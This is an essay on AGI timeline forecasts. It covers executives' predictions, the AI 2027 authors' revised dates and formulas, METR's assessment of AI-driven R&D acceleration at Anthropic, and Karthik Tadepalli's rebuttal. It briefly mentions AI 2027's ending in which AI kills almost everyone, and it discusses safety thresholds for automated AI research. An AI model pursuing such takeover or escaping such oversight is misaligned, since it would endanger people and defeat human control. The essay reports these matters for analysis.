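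Musk's forecast was clearly wrong, since at the end of 2025 AI still had trouble with errands that any office worker can do. The verdict on Altman is too harsh. He said only that agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce, which is a hard forecast to get wrong. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Agents had arrived more or less on time in programming, but not in other kinds of work.

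Amodei made his forecast in March 2025, and added that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. He didn't limit the claim to his own company. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, a year after the forecast's deadline. That figure doesn't show when Anthropic passed 90%, and it covers one company that is unusually keen on using AI. The forecast was wrong about the date and how widely the change would spread, but right about the direction of change.

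Writing the code is also a much easier milestone to reach than doing the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anyone who took "90% of code" to mean 90% of the work would have overestimated AI's share several times over.

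The date Anthropic forecast for powerful AI is only months away. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. It gave the company some credit for making a forecast at all, but criticized the vague wording and the lack of intermediate predictions.

### Commercial motive or inside knowledge?

Company leaders have an incentive to say that AGI is near, because they raise money from people who hope to own part of it and recruit researchers who want to build it. They also see unreleased models and internal results before anyone else. Either the incentive or the early access would lead them to give earlier dates than other people, so the reason for their forecasts can't be determined from the dates alone.

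The failed forecasts fit the commercial explanation better than the inside-knowledge one. Inside knowledge should help most with forecasts about the next year or so, because a company already has its next model in training. Yet Musk's and Amodei's forecasts over that period were both too early.

Neither explanation fits Legg well, because he gave his date before he had a company to promote or its results to study. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies, so we should expect some optimism among company leaders even without inside information or a commercial motive.

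The best evidence for inside knowledge is a case where a company was more cautious in public than in private. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

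Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed that threshold by mid-July. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have publicized the higher number, but crossing a safety threshold brings scrutiny, so self-interest can also lead a company to understate its progress.

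Insiders can also be wrong about their own work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of judging such things. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Employees know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but their impressions of how much those models help them should be checked against other evidence.

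### The authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about how AI might develop. In the story, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by half in early 2026, programs nearly as well as a whole team of engineers by early 2027, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

The year in *AI 2027*'s title was never a confident prediction. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was about 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. The team kept the story's dates because changing them would have taken a lot of work and everyone on the team still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year.

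The authors forecast several milestones. An "Automated Coder" is AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. With a "superhuman AI researcher," a company would rather have AI do its research alone than have the best human researchers do it without AI. TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is what the authors usually mean by AGI.

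In January 2026, several newspapers presented the default results on AI Futures Project's new forecasting website as Kokotajlo's view, but those results were based on Lifland's assumptions. The group has since changed the default.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both used to expect a much longer wait. In early 2020, Kokotajlo's median was about 2050, or 30 years away, as reconstructed from the 40% chance he gave for 2040. By November 2020, he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in the meantime, and Cotra had released her draft report. Lifland's median was about 2050 in July 2022. This was ten years earlier than his previous date, which he revised because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

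Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, and his median forecast for AGI fell from 2029 to 2027. He left in 2024 but still gave 2027 in January 2025. Any commercial motive would have weakened when he left, so the forecast probably reflected what he believed, whether that belief came from inside knowledge or from his colleagues.

| Date of forecast | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland | TED-AI, Kokotajlo | TED-AI, Lifland |
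|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

Both forecasters moved to later dates during 2025, and Kokotajlo said that November that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

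By April 2026 both had reversed direction. Kokotajlo and colleagues had switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon data and added recent models. Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the length of tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one.

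Kokotajlo's median date also depended heavily on his expectation that doublings of the 80% time horizon would speed up. That horizon was about 1.5 hours that April, so it needed 10.4 doublings to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. At a constant four months each, the doublings would take until autumn 2029, more than a year after his median. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up.

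In August the group added a method that relies less on this assumption. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift of an Automated Coder and D is the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central values were U = 2, A = 20 and D = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. His median was earlier, partly because he also used other methods.

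The forecast is weakest on U, the amount AI helps programmers today, because nobody has measured it well. An Anthropic staff survey gave about 4, which would move the date to September 2027. A METR study found at most 1.2, which would move it to about May 2029, though METR thought its own figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The two estimates put the date about 20 months apart.

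Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who wrote the August update, also differed greatly in how sure they were. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland therefore saw a 10% chance that programming would still need people more than 44 years after the update.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November METR released the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that most information of this kind had come from AI companies themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and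 staffing. METR accepted no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

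Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The benchmarks have clear answers and are becoming too easy for the best models, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

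Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer fit the data once METR included unreleased models.

METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

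Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Releasing it might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. But readers have to take METR's word for the 80% figure, which matters most for forecasting.

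### Why the estimate moved forecasts

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's date moved further. It must have moved at least two years earlier in three months, because his August median for the easier Automated Coder milestone was January 2030.

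They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. They estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged that events overall were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

Cotra had pointed out that the speed-up may compound, so it mattered more than a few good benchmark results would have. She considered METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

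Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI would become a superhuman AI researcher. Projecting the recent pace in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, even with no further acceleration. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI performs gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much faster they were working gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 after they discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. These results agree fairly well, but nearly all the methods use data from Anthropic, so if something about that company or its figures is misleading, most of the results will be wrong for the same reason.

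There is also a question about how far one report should move anyone. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Suppose a person starts at 4% and thinks METR would be ten times as likely to report such a speed-up if it were real than if it weren't. Their new probability should be

(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29%.

Moving from the model's 4% to 80% would require a report almost a hundred times more likely if the speed-up were real than if it were not. The group had other evidence too, and may never have put much trust in the 4%. It now treats the model's failure as something to explain. The November revision was therefore partly a correction to the method, like some of the 2025 revisions, and partly a response to news about AI.

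Lifland and his colleagues also want governments and companies to pause or slow AI development, and an early date supports that case. But in 2025 they moved their dates later, even though keeping the earlier ones would have been more convenient for them.

Mowshowitz, who thought people should have revised sooner, notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Outsiders had apparently discounted the company's statements as hype, and in this case the discount was too large. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, although it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

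### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes about AI progress, published an explanation of METR's report that largely agreed with it. Two weeks later he decided that people were revising their forecasts too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. *AI 2027* treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI as one more research problem, which such a researcher would soon solve. People who expect AGI late usually reject that step. They think AI will lack data about other kinds of work, or will struggle with work whose quality is hard to judge, and nothing METR found at Anthropic is evidence for or against this.

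An AI that does research can test a new training method within a week. But to train a model to advise companies on tax, for example, it may need thousands of real cases and the judgments of experienced lawyers, some of which take years to prove right or wrong. A superhuman AI researcher might find a way to learn from far fewer cases, but METR's data can't show whether it would. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 because of this obstacle could accept all of METR's findings and keep the same date.

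His other main argument is about computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in the amount used for training, but not in the amount used for experiments. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Tadepalli calculates that twice the expected computing power for experiments would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly did expand its computing power for experiments, because each experiment is more useful when researchers have more good ideas to test.

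Doubling the computing power for experiments would not overturn METR's conclusion. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.24 accounts for only 31% of a doubling, which leaves 69% for AI and anything else. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) assumes that Anthropic expanded its research computing in proportion to how much AI helped its staff. Under that assumption, AI's direct share falls below half, and its own contribution to the speed-up drops from a factor of 1.7 to less than √2 (about 1.4).

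Nobody outside Anthropic can check that assumption. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending on this scale could pay for many more experiments, but the total doesn't show how much went to research or whether that part grew faster than before. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of any speed-up. Whether the cause is direct or indirect matters for forecasting, because a speed-up that needs ever more chips will slow when the money or the chips run short.

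Tadepalli also doubts what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. The reported speed-up of 12 times came from informal polls on the company's messaging system, which employees answered with emoji. Even a speed-up of 7 would have odd consequences. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computation^0.45,

so making labor 7 times as fast is worth as much as multiplying the computation by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing power to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli suspects that few of its researchers would agree.

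OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 by the same formula. This kind of question is probably more reliable because it makes people think about what they would give up. But the result measures only the improvement since GPT-5.2, which was already useful, and it comes from a different company. The speed-up at Anthropic could be well above 1.3 and still far below 12.

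Google DeepMind's progress gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. Six months earlier, its public models were well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its new Gemini models have closed much of the gap. If AI were making the leaders' research many times faster, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He concedes that the leaders may have much better models that they haven't released.

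His objections weaken the case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they do more damage to the case for AGI soon afterward. Lifland and his colleagues allow for some of this, since they are noticeably less sure of TED-AI before 2028 than of the researcher. Suppose they give the researcher a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. Assuming TED-AI can't come first, they must then think that if the researcher arrives by that date, TED-AI has at least a 71% chance of doing so too. Someone who accepts the 70% but gives that second step a 10% chance would give AGI only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.
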